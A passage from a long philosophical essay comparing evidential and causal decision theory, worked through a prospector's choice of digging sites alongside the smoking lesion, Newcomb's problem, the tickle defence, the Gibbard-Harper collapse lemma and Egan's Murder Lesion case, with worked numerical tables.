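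Dohrn takes a counterexample to DeRose from Andy Egan, and it is just as awkward for Krzyżanowska. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. Egan thinks Paul shouldn't press it, and Dohrn finds this hard to deny. But Paul reasons from pressing the button to the best explanation for it, that he is a psychopath, and from there to his own death. If he is right to reason this way, an agent may sometimes consider what an act would reveal about him when deciding whether to do it. Paul's case differs from Sophie's choice of career, though, because pressing the button would itself cause his death.

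Dohrn also denies that Zack has to backtrack. Zack could start from Pete's method, which is to find out Stone's hand and call exactly when Pete's is better, and deduce that Pete wins whenever he calls. Dohrn thinks the sentence is useless to Pete because it holds only while he follows that method. If he reasoned instead, "If I call, I will win, so I should call", he would no longer be comparing the cards, and the sentence would lose its support. Dohrn holds generally that a conditional is useless in a deliberation if one can accept it only by assuming that the deliberation doesn't depend on it.

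The same rule explains much of what is wrong with the professor's reasoning. He has a good record because he has judged his options on their merits. If he starts choosing options because "if I choose it, it must be good", he is no longer choosing in the way that earned him the record. But Dohrn's rule doesn't obviously exclude Sophie's conditional. DeRose stipulates that her choice would remain strong evidence of the condition even after she learned of the connection, so she could use the conditional in deliberation without undermining it.

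Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, argues that a much simpler conditional is enough, the *material conditional*, in which "if A, C" means only "either not A, or C". His version of the riverboat uses three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Pete holds the 1 and his opponent, Gus, holds the 2. Pete can quit and keep the $1,000 he has already won, or play, which doubles his money if his card is higher and loses it all if it is lower. Zack has seen Gus's card and trusts Pete not to do anything stupid. Jack has seen both cards. Given that Gus has the 2, there are four possibilities.

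| Pete's card | What Pete does | Result | Possible for all Zack knows? | Possible for all Jack knows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plays | loses everything | no | yes |
| 1 | quits | keeps $1,000 | yes | yes |
| 3 | plays | doubles his money | yes | no |
| 3 | quits | keeps $1,000 | no | no |

Zack has ruled out that Pete plays and loses, and Jack has ruled out that Pete plays and wins. If Pete quits, both men's conditionals are true. While Pete is deciding, he considers it possible that he plays the 1 and loses, so he doesn't believe Zack's conditional.

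Bonanno needs two assumptions to get this result. One is that a deliberating agent regards every available act as possible. Otherwise, once Pete was sure he would quit, he would have to accept "if I play, I will win" simply because he wasn't going to play. The other is that the agent considers the same facts possible, with the same probabilities, whichever act he is supposing. Zack breaks this rule by pairing playing with the 3 and quitting with the 1, which is fine for a spectator. For the prospector, the rule keeps the odds at 9 to 1 whichever site he supposes digging at. Bonanno therefore gets the right answers by not letting deliberators treat their own acts as evidence about the facts. A causal decision theorist could accept the answers and reply that Bonanno has built counterfactual supposition into the agent's beliefs instead of into the conditional.

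Bonanno defends this restriction with a case in which Paul keeps reversing his decision. Paul reviews his life, becomes certain that he isn't a psychopath and decides to press the button. A friend then tells him about a study in which every psychopath was certain of not being one, while only some of the other people were. If 1% of people are psychopaths and a tenth of the rest share Paul's certainty, he should put his own chance of being one at about 9%. Suppose that is enough to make him decide not to press. The friend adds that every psychopath in the study chose to press a fake version of the button. Paul's decision not to press is then evidence that he isn't a psychopath, so he might as well press after all. Bonanno takes this as a strong sign that deliberators shouldn't treat their own beliefs or acts as evidence. It could also mean that Paul should keep the evidence and look for a decision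 he would still make after taking it into account.

### Why grammar does not settle the matter

Subjunctives can backtrack too. In an example of David Lewis's, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he were to ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and then Jack would help him. An admirer of Pete's could likewise argue that if Pete were to call, he would have to be holding the better hand, and so he would win. Cantwell calls Gibbard and Harper's choice of the subjunctive unfortunate because it allows this sort of reasoning about the past. He instead builds CDT on indicatives, which he takes to be about futures that are still open.

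Philosophers disagree about how to classify conditionals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals*, some theorists group conditionals about the future that contain "will" with those that contain "would", and not with the other indicatives. *Jackson Classifying Conditionals* uses the Sly Pete case to attack the standard classification, and puts "future indicative" and "past subjunctive" in scare quotes to show strong dislike of the terms. For Bonanno, the different forms mark stages of a single decision. A man in a hotel shower thinks, "If I turn on the right tap, I will get cold water." Once he has decided on the left tap, he would express the same belief about the plumbing by saying, "If I were to turn on the right tap, I would get cold water."

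The example of the professor and his tyres comes from the LessWrong post *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, which uses the labels in yet another way. It applies "subjunctive" to the case where the professor trusts himself and infers that he had a good reason, and "counterfactual" to the case where he slashes his tyres here and now and regrets it. Philosophers use "subjunctive" for the second kind of supposition, so a reader who assumes their usage would think the post blames the professor's mistake on the kind of supposition that avoids it. It is safer to ask what the speaker is holding fixed, which for the professor is either his own good sense or the empty page in his diary.

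## What one's own choice is evidence of: evidential decision theory

EDT lets the professor keep his faith in his own good sense while he ranks his options. Its formula, which comes from Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision*, is the one that gave the prospector's conditional values:

E[U | a] = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

Philosophers call this the *news value* of an act, because it measures how welcome the agent would find the news that he was going to do it. For the prospector, the news value is 9.94 at a and 13.57 at b. Taken at face value, EDT therefore implies that step 4 of the professor's argument is correct and that the prospector should go to b on a day when he has smelled nothing there.

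If he took that advice every day, he would find gold on 100 days out of 1,000 and earn 2 a day on average, instead of the 9 he would get by always digging at a. The 13.57 would no longer apply to him, because he would be picking the right site only 10% of the time. Some defenders of EDT reply that the formula is fine and that he has left out something he knows about himself.

### The smoking lesion

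The standard test case is an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause cancer, but some people have a lesion that causes both cancer and a fondness for smoking. Susan knows this and would enjoy a cigarette. According to *smoking lesion*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, she should smoke under CDT, since smoking can't affect whether she gets cancer, but not under naive EDT, because smoking is strongly correlated with cancer.

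An invented example shows how much the two theories differ. Out of 1,000 people, 200 have the lesion. All 200 get cancer, and nobody else does. Of those 200, 180 smoke, as do 80 of the other 800. A smoker then has a 69.2% chance of cancer and a non-smoker a 2.7% chance. If a cigarette is worth 1 to Susan and cancer is worth −100, smoking has a news value of −68.2 and abstaining −2.7. But abstaining won't remove a lesion. If she uses the 20% of people who have a lesion as her chance of cancer for both choices, smoking is worth −19 and abstaining −20.

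Ellery Eells complained in 1984 that the example is contrived, because the people in it have to choose while unsure of their own desires. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) adds that the statistics couldn't hold in a population that follows EDT, because nobody there would smoke, so smoking couldn't be correlated with the lesion. Susan's figures could be right only if she lived, without knowing it, among people who decide differently from her.

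The prospector's case is harder to dismiss. His figures come from his own past, when he chose by instinct, but he is now applying them to a choice he is making by calculation. Anyone who usually goes by instinct and occasionally stops to calculate could be in his position.

### The tickle defence

Suppose the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving. In the example, 180 people with the lesion and 80 people without it have the craving. People act on their cravings, with a few exceptions unrelated to the lesion. Susan notices that she has the craving, so her chance of cancer is 69.2% whether or not she smokes. Smoking is now worth −68.2 to her and abstaining −69.2, so smoking is the better choice under EDT. The earlier figure of −2.7 for abstaining applied to people without the craving.

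The craving is the "tickle" that gives the defence its name. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains how Eells extended the idea to people who feel nothing so convenient. A *metatickle* is a proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires, and Eells thought that a sophisticated agent always has one available. In Susan's case, his argument goes like this:

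1. The lesion can affect what Susan does only by affecting what she believes and wants.
2. When she chooses, she knows what she believes and wants.
3. So her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion.
4. Smoking is evidence of cancer only because it is evidence of the lesion, so her choice gives her no further evidence about cancer either.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the step to 3 in symbols. Let T be a full description of Susan's beliefs and desires, C the lesion and A the act of smoking. If the lesion works only through T, then P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C). Among people with the same beliefs and desires, those with the lesion are no more likely to smoke. Independence is symmetric, so P(C | A and T) = P(C | T), and T screens off the act from the lesion. Once Susan knows T, she assigns the lesion the same probability whether or not she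 smokes, just as a causal decision theorist would.

Premise 1 also requires that the lesion not affect how Susan decides. If it made people worse at reasoning, two people with identical beliefs and desires might choose differently because only one of them had the lesion, and their choices would again be evidence of whether they had it. Eells thought a rational agent could neglect this possibility because her training, genes and whatever else makes her rational would overwhelm any such influence.

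Jeffrey's own version does not rely on hidden causes. An agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, which can reflect what she has learned by deliberating. So she should ask which option will look best once she has made up her mind, an idea that became known as ratifiability.

### Two kinds of morning

The prospector's skill at picking sites might also show itself as a feeling. Suppose he feels drawn to one of the sites before he sets out, and has always dug where he felt drawn. He is then drawn to a on 860 of the 1,000 days in the earlier table and to b on the other 140. Each site has one value for the days he is drawn to a and one for the days he is drawn to b.

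| What he feels | Value of digging at a | Value of digging at b |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn to a | 9.94 | 0.12 |
| Drawn to b | 3.21 | 13.57 |

When he compared 9.94 with 13.57, he took one figure from each row. Site a is worth 9.94 on mornings when he is drawn to a, and site b is worth 13.57 on mornings when he is drawn to b, but he can never choose between those two figures on the same morning. If he is drawn to a, he should compare 9.94 with 0.12 and dig at a. If he is drawn to b, he should compare 3.21 with 13.57 and dig at b. EDT gives the right answer both times, provided he uses what he knows about his inclination.

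Today he feels drawn to neither site. If he is equally likely to feel nothing wherever the gold is, then feeling nothing is no evidence of where it is, and a is worth 9 and b is worth 2. But suppose he feels nothing on only a tenth of the days when the gold is at a, and on nine-tenths of the days when it is at b. Out of 1,000 days, he then feels nothing on 90 days when the gold is at a and on 90 days when it is at b. Given that he feels nothing today, the gold is equally likely to be at either site, so a is worth 5 and b is worth 10, and he should go to b because he feels nothing.

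An inclination is good evidence to the extent that the facts produced it. The prospector is drawn to b on 95% of the days when the gold is there and on 5% of the days when it isn't, so feeling drawn there multiplies the odds on b by 19. A man who is drawn to b because the prize is bigger would feel the same wherever the gold was, so he should not change the odds. The prospector could also work out the figure of 13.57, get excited about b, and mistake his excitement for an inclination that the gold produced. He would do better to note which way he is leaning before he calculates.

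Once he has taken his inclination into account, digging gives him no further evidence about the gold, as long as his reasons for going against that inclination have nothing to do with the gold. For example, if a sore knee sometimes keeps him from walking to the site he prefers, his staying away is evidence about his knee rather than about the gold.

### Can deliberation do the job?

Eells and Jeffrey assumed that an agent who thinks long enough will reach the state of self-knowledge they describe. Brian Skyrms tried to model how she would reach it, and found that she could get stuck before reaching it. He used *Newcomb's problem*, in which an agent sees an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the closed box if he expected her to take it alone, and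 left it empty if he expected her to take both.

Huttegger calculates that if she thinks the predictor is right 90% of the time, the news value is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. Naive EDT therefore recommends taking one box, although taking both would bring her $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. According to the metatickle argument, the predictor must have relied on something that shows up in her beliefs and desires. Once she knows those, her choice gives her no further evidence about whether the closed box contains the million, so she should take both.

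In Skyrms's model, she starts out unsure what she will do and becomes steadily more confident that she will take whichever option currently has the higher news value. While she is undecided, her choice is strong evidence about the million, so she leans towards taking one box. But the evidence weakens as she becomes more certain of her choice, whichever it is. Eventually the chance of finding the million is only a tenth of a percentage point higher if she takes one box than if she takes both. That difference is worth $1,000, exactly the sum in the open box, so the options are tied and she stops leaning further. Skyrms wrote that such an agent is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

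Eells replied that an agent under pressure to act wouldn't stay undecided. Huttegger objects that being in a hurry isn't part of the agent's beliefs or preferences, so Eells had in effect proposed a new decision theory. In Huttegger's model, the agent keeps examining her attitudes after the options tie. She has no good reason to stop, because her choice is still slightly correlated with the million and she may yet find out why. As the correlation continues to shrink, taking both boxes comes to look better, and she becomes certain that she will take both. Huttegger calls the process that shrinks the correlation the *independence dynamics*.

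The model doesn't specify the odds at which the correlation should disappear. Those odds don't matter in Newcomb's problem, since taking both boxes is better by $1,000 at any odds, but Khan shows that they do matter in Death in Damascus. In this case, Tereza can stay in Damascus or pay a small price to flee to Aleppo. Death, who is good at predicting people, will be waiting in one of the two cities. Khan considers an agent who starts with one probability for each option and moves both at the same rate until they meet in the middle. Tereza then ends up certain to stay, whereas under a leading causal theory she flees with probability 0.474.

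The prospector does badly under the same rule. He starts with a 0.6% chance of gold at b if he digs at a, and a 67.9% chance if he digs at b. If the two figures move toward each other at the same rate, they meet at 34.2%. At those odds, b is worth 6.84 and a is worth 6.58, so he still goes to b. He no longer treats his choice as evidence, but he has let it shift the odds on b from 10% to 34.2%. To get back to 10%, he would have to weight each starting figure by how often he makes that choice (86% for a, 14% for b). So an evidential decision theorist who follows Huttegger still has to explain why deliberation should end at the odds the evidence supports.

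### When looking inward is not enough

Suppose the prospector's feelings are only part of his skill. On his way to a, he sometimes catches a faint scent from b without noticing it and finds that he has turned round. When he is drawn to a, he turns round on half of the days when the gold is at b and on one in 1,000 of the days when it isn't. If he is drawn to a and digs at b anyway, there is about a 75% chance of gold there.

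One morning he feels drawn to *a* and calculates before leaving. EDT values *b* at 14.90 and *a* at 9.97, even though he has used everything he can learn by introspection. Nothing has happened yet to turn him away from *a*, and *b* is actually worth 0.12. The tickle defence fails here because his skill works partly through processes he cannot notice.

Lewis raised his objection on behalf of people who lack self-knowledge and so are only partly rational. He conceded that a fully rational agent can't face a Newcomb problem. Huttegger answers that one should compare the best versions of EDT and CDT, and that CDT is demanding too, since its followers must weigh every relevant causal connection. Looking inward also needn't be conscious, because if people can have unconscious beliefs, they can have unconscious beliefs about those beliefs.

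Huttegger accepts that hidden influences can defeat the defence. An agent acts *with integrity* if her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she endorses, and Huttegger claims only that EDT and CDT agree for agents who expect to act with integrity. On this view, other agents expect to be less than fully effective as agents. But for a skilled person, the hidden influence may be the skill itself. It is strange to describe the prospector as less than fully effective when turning round makes him more likely to find gold.

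Frank Ramsey, whom Huttegger quotes, made the much bolder claim that a present decision is irrelevant to any past event for the person making it, although it can be a sign of the past to other people. If he was right, the prospector can never treat his choice as evidence of where the gold already lies, and EDT would give him the values 9 and 2. But that conflicts with the case of the unnoticed scent, where he knows that his turning round goes with gold at b. One could reply that the man who finds himself turning round hasn't decided anything. That may be true, but it would mean that many of his best digs were not decisions.

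Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defines Newcomb's problem so as to rule out the tickle defence: nothing the participant knows, including which way she is leaning, may change how accurate she thinks the predictor is, given her choice. Neal argues that such a problem could really arise, because a predictor using ordinary statistical patterns could be accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box. Neal thinks she should take both boxes in these realistic cases. If that is right, EDT gives the wrong recommendation in situations that real people could face, and a defender can't explain this away by calling those people partly rational.

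### Agents who don't know what they believe

Premise 2 of the metatickle argument is that the agent knows her own beliefs and desires. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory without Luminosity* (a condition is *luminous* if one can know that it holds whenever it holds), think nobody fully does. They show that, without full self-knowledge, following ordinary expected value can lead people into hopeless bets.

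In their example, Jane's credence, or degree of belief, that it will rain is 1/2, but she thinks there is only a 50% chance that this is her credence. Someone offers her a bet in which she loses $1 if her credence in rain is 1/2 and wins $2 if it is anything else. By her estimate the bet is worth 50 cents on average, so she takes it. But because her credence is 1/2, she was bound to lose, and could have won only if her credence had been different.

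Isaacs and Levinstein propose *self-confident* decision theories, which calculate expected value conditional on the agent's actual credences, desires and available acts, whether or not she knows what they are. A self-confident Jane turns the bet down. She may have no idea why, since she would still put the chance of winning at 50%. Despite the name, these theories assume only that an agent has the beliefs and desires she in fact has, not that she chooses well.

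Isaacs and Levinstein support the proposal with I. J. Good's theorem that an agent expects to do at least as well by using credences conditional on the true answer to a question, whatever that answer is. The theorem requires the agent's acts to be independent of the state of the world, which is in doubt for Susan and the prospector. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that the conditional credences should be more accurate, and that if EDT sometimes prefers the less accurate ones, that counts against EDT. This is a reasonable objection to EDT, but it doesn't prove that the new theory does better.

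One objection is that a decision theory should guide people, and people can't be guided by facts hidden from them. A self-confident agent might stake her life to win a nickel on a bet about her own credences, even while thinking it mad to do so. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that ordinary decision theory has the same problem, because someone who doesn't know her credence in rain can't tell whether the theory favours a bet on rain. A critic might also ask why agents shouldn't be "height-confident" and act as if they were sure of their actual height. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that decision theory already uses credences, desires and available acts, while height would be an extra ingredient, though they would willingly build a height-confident robot if someone could make its acts depend on its height.

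Their version of the smoking case shows how self-confident EDT can help. Susan knows she would rather smoke than not, but she doesn't know whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros. She is convinced that people who prefer one of the brands are especially likely to have the condition that causes cancer. Someone offers her a Camel. Under ordinary EDT, accepting it would be evidence that she prefers Camels, and possibly bad news. Self-confident EDT holds her actual preference fixed, so accepting the Camel can't be evidence about it. Susan can see that this is true whichever brand she prefers, so even without knowing which it is, she can work out that she should smoke.

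Fixing the prospector's beliefs and desires helps in the same way if his nose works by changing his beliefs without his noticing. On a morning with no scent, his credence in gold at b is 10%, though he isn't sure of that. Ordinary EDT lets him reason that if he dug at b, his credence must have been higher, and so he must have smelled something. Self-confident EDT fixes his credence at 10% and values b at 2. But if the scent turns him round without changing any belief or desire, his choice is still evidence of where the gold is, even with his beliefs and desires fixed.

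### "The other player will do whatever I do"

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating.

Some people still argue for cooperating. A player might say, "We are both rational and face the same problem, so we will reach the same answer. If I cooperate, the other player will too, and I will get 2. If I defect, the other player will too, and I will get 1. So I should cooperate." Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* cites versions of this argument from the 1970s by Steven Brams and Lawrence Davis, and others have applied the argument to players who are identical twins.

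A player who reasons like this uses her choice as evidence of what rationality requires, and uses that in turn as evidence of what the other player will do. If she thinks the two choices will match with probability r, her expected payoff is 2r from cooperating and 3 − 2r from defecting, so face-value EDT also recommends cooperating when r is above 75%.

The usual objection, Bonanno explains, is that the players choose independently. A player who considers switching from cooperating to defecting should keep the same beliefs about the other player, because her switch can't make the other player switch. The argument's own premises also raise a problem. If rationality gives only one answer, then one of her two options is irrational. If the answer is to defect, cooperating would be a mistake, and the other player, who is rational, would defect and leave her with nothing. She can predict mutual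 cooperation only by assuming that she remains rational while doing something that may not be rational.

The tickle defence leads to defection too. Jeffrey pointed out that by the time a player knows her own decision, she knows almost as much about the other player's choice as she will after acting. Suppose she has decided to cooperate and thinks the other player is 95% likely to do the same. If that probability no longer depends on what she now does, cooperating is worth 1.9 and defecting is worth 2.9.

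Bonanno nevertheless doubts that a belief in matching choices has to be irrational. Wolfgang Spohn argued that players can see their choices as having a common cause, without believing that either choice affects the other. Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green suggested that two players' choices might be linked like distant particles in quantum physics, which are correlated although neither acts on the other. Game theorists already allow such beliefs about other people. In an example of Robert Aumann's, a player who knows that two others went to the same business school can reasonably expect them to act alike, even though he doesn't know what the school teaches. Bonanno concludes that a player's belief that she and her opponent will act alike may be far-fetched without being irrational.

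But the third player is a spectator, like the prospector's daughter, and he learns from one graduate's choice because he never took the course. A graduate who remembers what the school taught has that evidence before she chooses, so she learns nothing more about her old classmate by cooperating. She could learn something from her choice only if the school had shaped her in ways she can't detect. Even then, Neal would tell her to defect, because cooperating can't change what her classmate does.

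## Whether causal decision theory avoids the error

Under CDT, the prospector should value site a at 9 and site b at 2, however good he thinks his nose is. He considers every hypothesis about how his takings depend on where he digs, and weights each one by how likely he now thinks it is:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A, K)

Each K is a *dependency hypothesis*, which specifies what each of the agent's options would lead to, and V(A, K) is the value of doing A if K is true. The prospector's two hypotheses are that the gold is at a and that it is at b. EDT's formula is the same sum with P(K | A) in place of P(K), so the two theories differ only in whether supposing that the agent does A can change the probability of K.

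That difference blocks step 4 of the professor's argument, because the sum contains only the probability he now gives to having a splendid reason. If he thinks there is one chance in a million that a stranger will pay him a fortune for slashing his four tyres, the expected value of slashing them is a millionth of that fortune minus the price of the tyres. In *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow describes CDT as the view that people should improve the world they find themselves in.

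Kment sets out an argument for CDT that appeals to a better-informed version of oneself. In Newcomb's problem, someone who knew what was in the closed box would take both boxes, whatever it contained. Since the agent knows this, she should take both without looking. The argument doesn't help the prospector, because if he knew where the gold was, he would dig there, and that could be either site. His decision depends entirely on the odds he uses, so CDT protects him from the error only if those odds are right.

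### The version with counterfactuals

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, express the same idea in conditionals. Write A □→ O for "if I did A, O would result", with the conditional in the subjunctive. Their formula is

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × V(O).

The gold is at b on 100 of the 1,000 days in the prospector's table. On each of those days, including the five when he dug at a, he would find the gold if he dug at b. The probability of this conditional is therefore 10%, and b is again worth 2.

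The formula assumes that there is always a fact about which outcome an act would produce. In an example from Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, a bet costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" are both false. Each gets probability zero, so the formula wrongly values the bet at zero, the same as declining it. David Lewis avoided this by using conditionals about chances, such as "if I took the bet, the chance of heads would be one half". Later versions by Howard Sobel and James Joyce allow for cases in which even the chances are unsettled.

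Joyce and Sobel use an operation called *imaging*, which moves the probability of each possible world to the world that would have resulted if the agent had done the act. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* treats imaging as the formal counterpart of counterfactual supposition. Someone who learns that she owns a Rolex should become more confident that she is rich, but supposing that she acquires one should make her less confident, because the watch is expensive. Imaging doesn't change the probability of anything the act doesn't affect, which in the prospector's case includes the location of the gold.

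This works only if the conditionals don't backtrack, as subjunctives sometimes do. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that in Newcomb's problem they do backtrack. A very reliable predictor gets the choice right in nearly all situations that resemble the actual one. So in the most similar situation in which the agent takes one box, the predictor expected it and the box contains the million. On that reading, Gibbard and Harper's formula recommends taking one box, as EDT does. A prospector with a perfect nose could likewise argue that in the most similar situation in which he digs at b, the gold is there, and so value b at 20.

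Dorst imagines a man deciding whether to take the only trip to the zoo he will ever make. If he were to go today, a year ago he would have been a year away from going to the zoo. That conditional is true, but his trip today doesn't cause anything that happened last year. Dorst concludes that causal theorists must either accept something much closer to evidential decision theory or stop defining their theory by counterfactuals. But they could also stipulate how to read the conditionals. According to Gallow, Brian Skyrms did this by holding fixed everything except the choice and what it causally influences, whether or not ordinary English conditionals work that way. The stipulation seems reasonable for a tool for making decisions.

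### Updating on the choice before making it

The formula also does not correct bad odds. Suppose that last night the prospector, thinking only of the bigger prize, decided to dig at b. This morning he is certain he will go there. He reasons that he usually picks the right site, so the gold is at b with probability 67.9%. He then applies CDT, using those odds for both sites as the theory requires, and finds that b is worth 13.57 and a only 3.21. He has avoided step 4 but still made the professor's mistake, because he used his faith in himself to set the odds before he compared the sites.

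Andy Egan argued in 2007 for the more careful approach of looking ahead separately for each option. Fusco reconstructs his reasoning in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*. People should normally revise their beliefs by conditioning on what they learn, and after acting, an agent will have learned what she did. Her beliefs about what her act would cause will then be better informed than they are now. So she should evaluate each act A by the beliefs she would have after learning that she had done A, which means replacing P(A □→ C) with P(A □→ C | A).

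This sounds like a refinement of CDT, since it still uses conditionals about what acts would bring about. But Gibbard and Harper had already proved that the new probability is just P(C | A), the one EDT uses:

1. By the definition of conditional probability, P(A □→ C | A) equals the probability that A and A □→ C are both true, divided by P(A).
2. Suppose the agent does A. Then "if I did A, C would result" is true exactly when C does result, because the situation in which she does A is the actual one.
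3. So "A and A □→ C" is true in exactly the same cases as "A and C", and the two have the same probability.
4. Therefore P(A □→ C | A) = P(A and C) / P(A) = P(C | A).

The prospector's table shows the same thing. "If I dug at b, I would find gold" is true on 100 of the 1,000 days, but on 95 of the 140 days when he does dig at b (67.9%). A prospector who looks ahead in Egan's way therefore values a at 9.94 and b at 13.57, as under EDT.

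### What the proof assumes

Step 1 needs P(A) to be above zero. Everything else depends on step 2, which combines two claims. The first is *modus ponens*, the ordinary rule for using a conditional, by which C is true if A and A □→ C are both true. The second is that if A and C are both true, then so is A □→ C. Together they amount to *strong centering*, the principle that when A is true, no other situation is as close to the actual one as it is to itself.

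Gibbard and Harper derived the second claim from modus ponens and a stronger principle, *conditional excluded middle*: either C would result if I did A, or not-C would. Suppose A and C are both true. If not-C would result from A, then C would be false by modus ponens, but C is true. So C would result from A.

Lewis rejected conditional excluded middle because of cases like a fair coin that nobody tosses, where it seems arbitrary for either "it would have landed heads" or "it would have landed tails" to be true. But the proof needs only strong centering, a weaker principle that Lewis accepted. Fusco also shows that the collapse recurs in Lewis's version with chances.

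Strong centering has critics too, including Lars Gundersen and Hannes Leitgeb, whom Fusco cites. If I toss a fair coin and it lands heads, centering makes "if I tossed it, it would land heads" true, but one may feel that only "it might land heads" was true. *Letters from long ago* instead defends a version of CDT that favours centering and uses "centred" chances. If an act in fact led to some very unlikely event, the centred chance of that event given the act was one.

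The prospector can't avoid the collapse by agreeing with the critics of centering. If he digs at b and the gold is there, he finds it because it is there, not by luck. The formula with dependency hypotheses also collapses without centering, since replacing P(K) with P(K | A) turns it into EDT's formula by the ordinary rules of probability.

Fusco considers two replies for a causal theorist. The theorist could accept the proof and conclude that Egan's appeal to later beliefs was really the old evidential argument. Fusco prefers to deny that people should always revise their beliefs about such conditionals by conditioning. Conditioning also fails in other cases. For example, someone who has ruled out rain and then accepts that it might rain should give rain some probability, but conditioning can never raise a probability from zero. Fusco suggests that once an agent has acted, her beliefs about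 what chances the act would produce should instead directly determine her new beliefs.

Taken literally, that rule is too strict. If the prospector found himself digging at b without knowing why, he would have to keep his confidence in gold there at 10%, although he is right on 95 out of 140 such days. He can reasonably become more confident once he has chosen b, but he needs a reason not to use that confidence when making the choice.

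He may well want to defer to his better-informed later self, but he has two possible later selves, and they disagree. The one who has dug at b thinks there is a 67.9% chance of gold at b, while the one who has dug at a puts that chance at 0.6%. He thinks he has a 14% chance of becoming the first and an 86% chance of becoming the second. Weighted by those chances, their opinions average 10%, which is what he believes already. Egan's method instead assesses each site by deferring to the later self who chose it, who is also the one with the more favourable opinion of it.

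### Choices that count against themselves

Egan's examples are harder to dismiss than his general argument. In Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator called Alfred. She wants to shoot him only if she will hit him. A certain brain lesion gives people murderous tendencies and bad aim. Mary is fairly confident that she doesn't have it, and doesn't expect to shoot.

In Joyce's version, shooting is worth −30 if Mary has the lesion and 10 if she doesn't, and not shooting is worth 0. If p is her credence that she has the lesion, the expected value of shooting is −30p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 40p, which is above zero only when p is below 1/4. Mary's credence starts below 1/4, so according to CDT, it seems she should shoot. But deciding to shoot would be strong evidence that she has the lesion and will miss. Egan thinks she plainly shouldn't shoot.

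Mary's problem has the same structure as the prospector's. The lesion influences her choice and determines what it would achieve, but her choice doesn't affect the lesion. The difference is that choosing to shoot is evidence against shooting, while choosing to dig at b is evidence for digging there. Anyone who thinks Mary should take account of what her choice would reveal therefore has to explain why the prospector shouldn't do the same.

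Joyce (2012), in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory*, replied that Egan had made Mary stop deliberating too early, and that she should act on her estimates only once they reflect all the evidence freely available to her, including evidence from her own deliberation. Suppose her credence in the lesion would be 70% if she were certain she would shoot and 10% if she were certain she would not. At first she thinks she is 10% likely to shoot, so her credence in the lesion is 16% and shooting is worth 3.6. She therefore leans towards shooting, which raises her credence in the lesion. If she comes to think she is 50% likely to shoot, that credence is 40% and shooting is worth −6, so she leans back. She settles when she thinks she is 25% likely to shoot, because her credence in the lesion is then also 25% and both options are worth 0.

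On Joyce's view, CDT then permits either choice. Whichever she makes, she will wish she had made the other. If she shoots, her credence in the lesion rises to 70% and she values shooting at −18. If she doesn't, it drops to 10% and she thinks shooting would have been worth 6. Joyce holds that a rational person can make a choice she knows she will regret. She has to do what looks best given the beliefs she has when she chooses, not those she will acquire only by choosing.

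This answers the charge that CDT requires Mary to shoot. It doesn't fully answer Egan, because it makes shooting one of two acceptable options and he thinks shooting is wrong. Mary can foresee that she would regret one option three times as much as the other, but on Joyce's account this gives her no reason to choose the one she would regret less. A critic who finds this intolerable will want a theory that takes foreseen regret into account.

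One proposal is to accept only a *ratifiable* option, one that still looks best if you suppose you have decided on it. Neither of Mary's options is ratifiable. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, makes the same point about Egan's button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth −90 to a psychopath and 10 to anyone else, and not pressing is worth 0. If Paul decides to press, he is sure that he is a psychopath and would rather not press. If he decides not to, he is sure that he isn't one and would rather press. Requiring ratifiability would leave him with no rational choice, though Wedgwood thinks he obviously shouldn't press.

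### Choices that support themselves

In one sense of "ought", what a person ought to do depends only on what she believes. In this sense, someone offered poisoned hors d'oeuvres at a party ought to eat them if she has no reason to suspect them. In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden (2015) examine theories on which what a person ought to do in this sense can depend on what she believes she will do. They call this *decision dependence*. In their terms, Mary's decision to shoot is self-frustrating and the prospector's decision to dig at b is self-reinforcing.

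Site b is better than site a when the prospector's credence p that there is gold at b exceeds 1/3, since 20p is then more than 10(1 − p). That credence is 0.679 given that he chooses b and 0.006 given that he chooses a, so each site looks better on the assumption that he chooses it. Both options are therefore ratifiable, whereas Paul had no ratifiable option. Since both sites pass the test, the prospector can't use it to decide where to dig.

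Joyce's advice to keep deliberating also needs care here. The table shows what happens if the prospector keeps the probability of gold given each choice fixed and lets his confidence about what he will do change the overall probability of gold.

| How likely he thinks he is to dig at b | Credence in gold at b | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 9.94 | 0.12 |
| 14% | 10.0% | 9.00 | 2.00 |
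| 50% | 34.2% | 6.58 | 6.84 |
| 80% | 54.4% | 4.56 | 10.88 |
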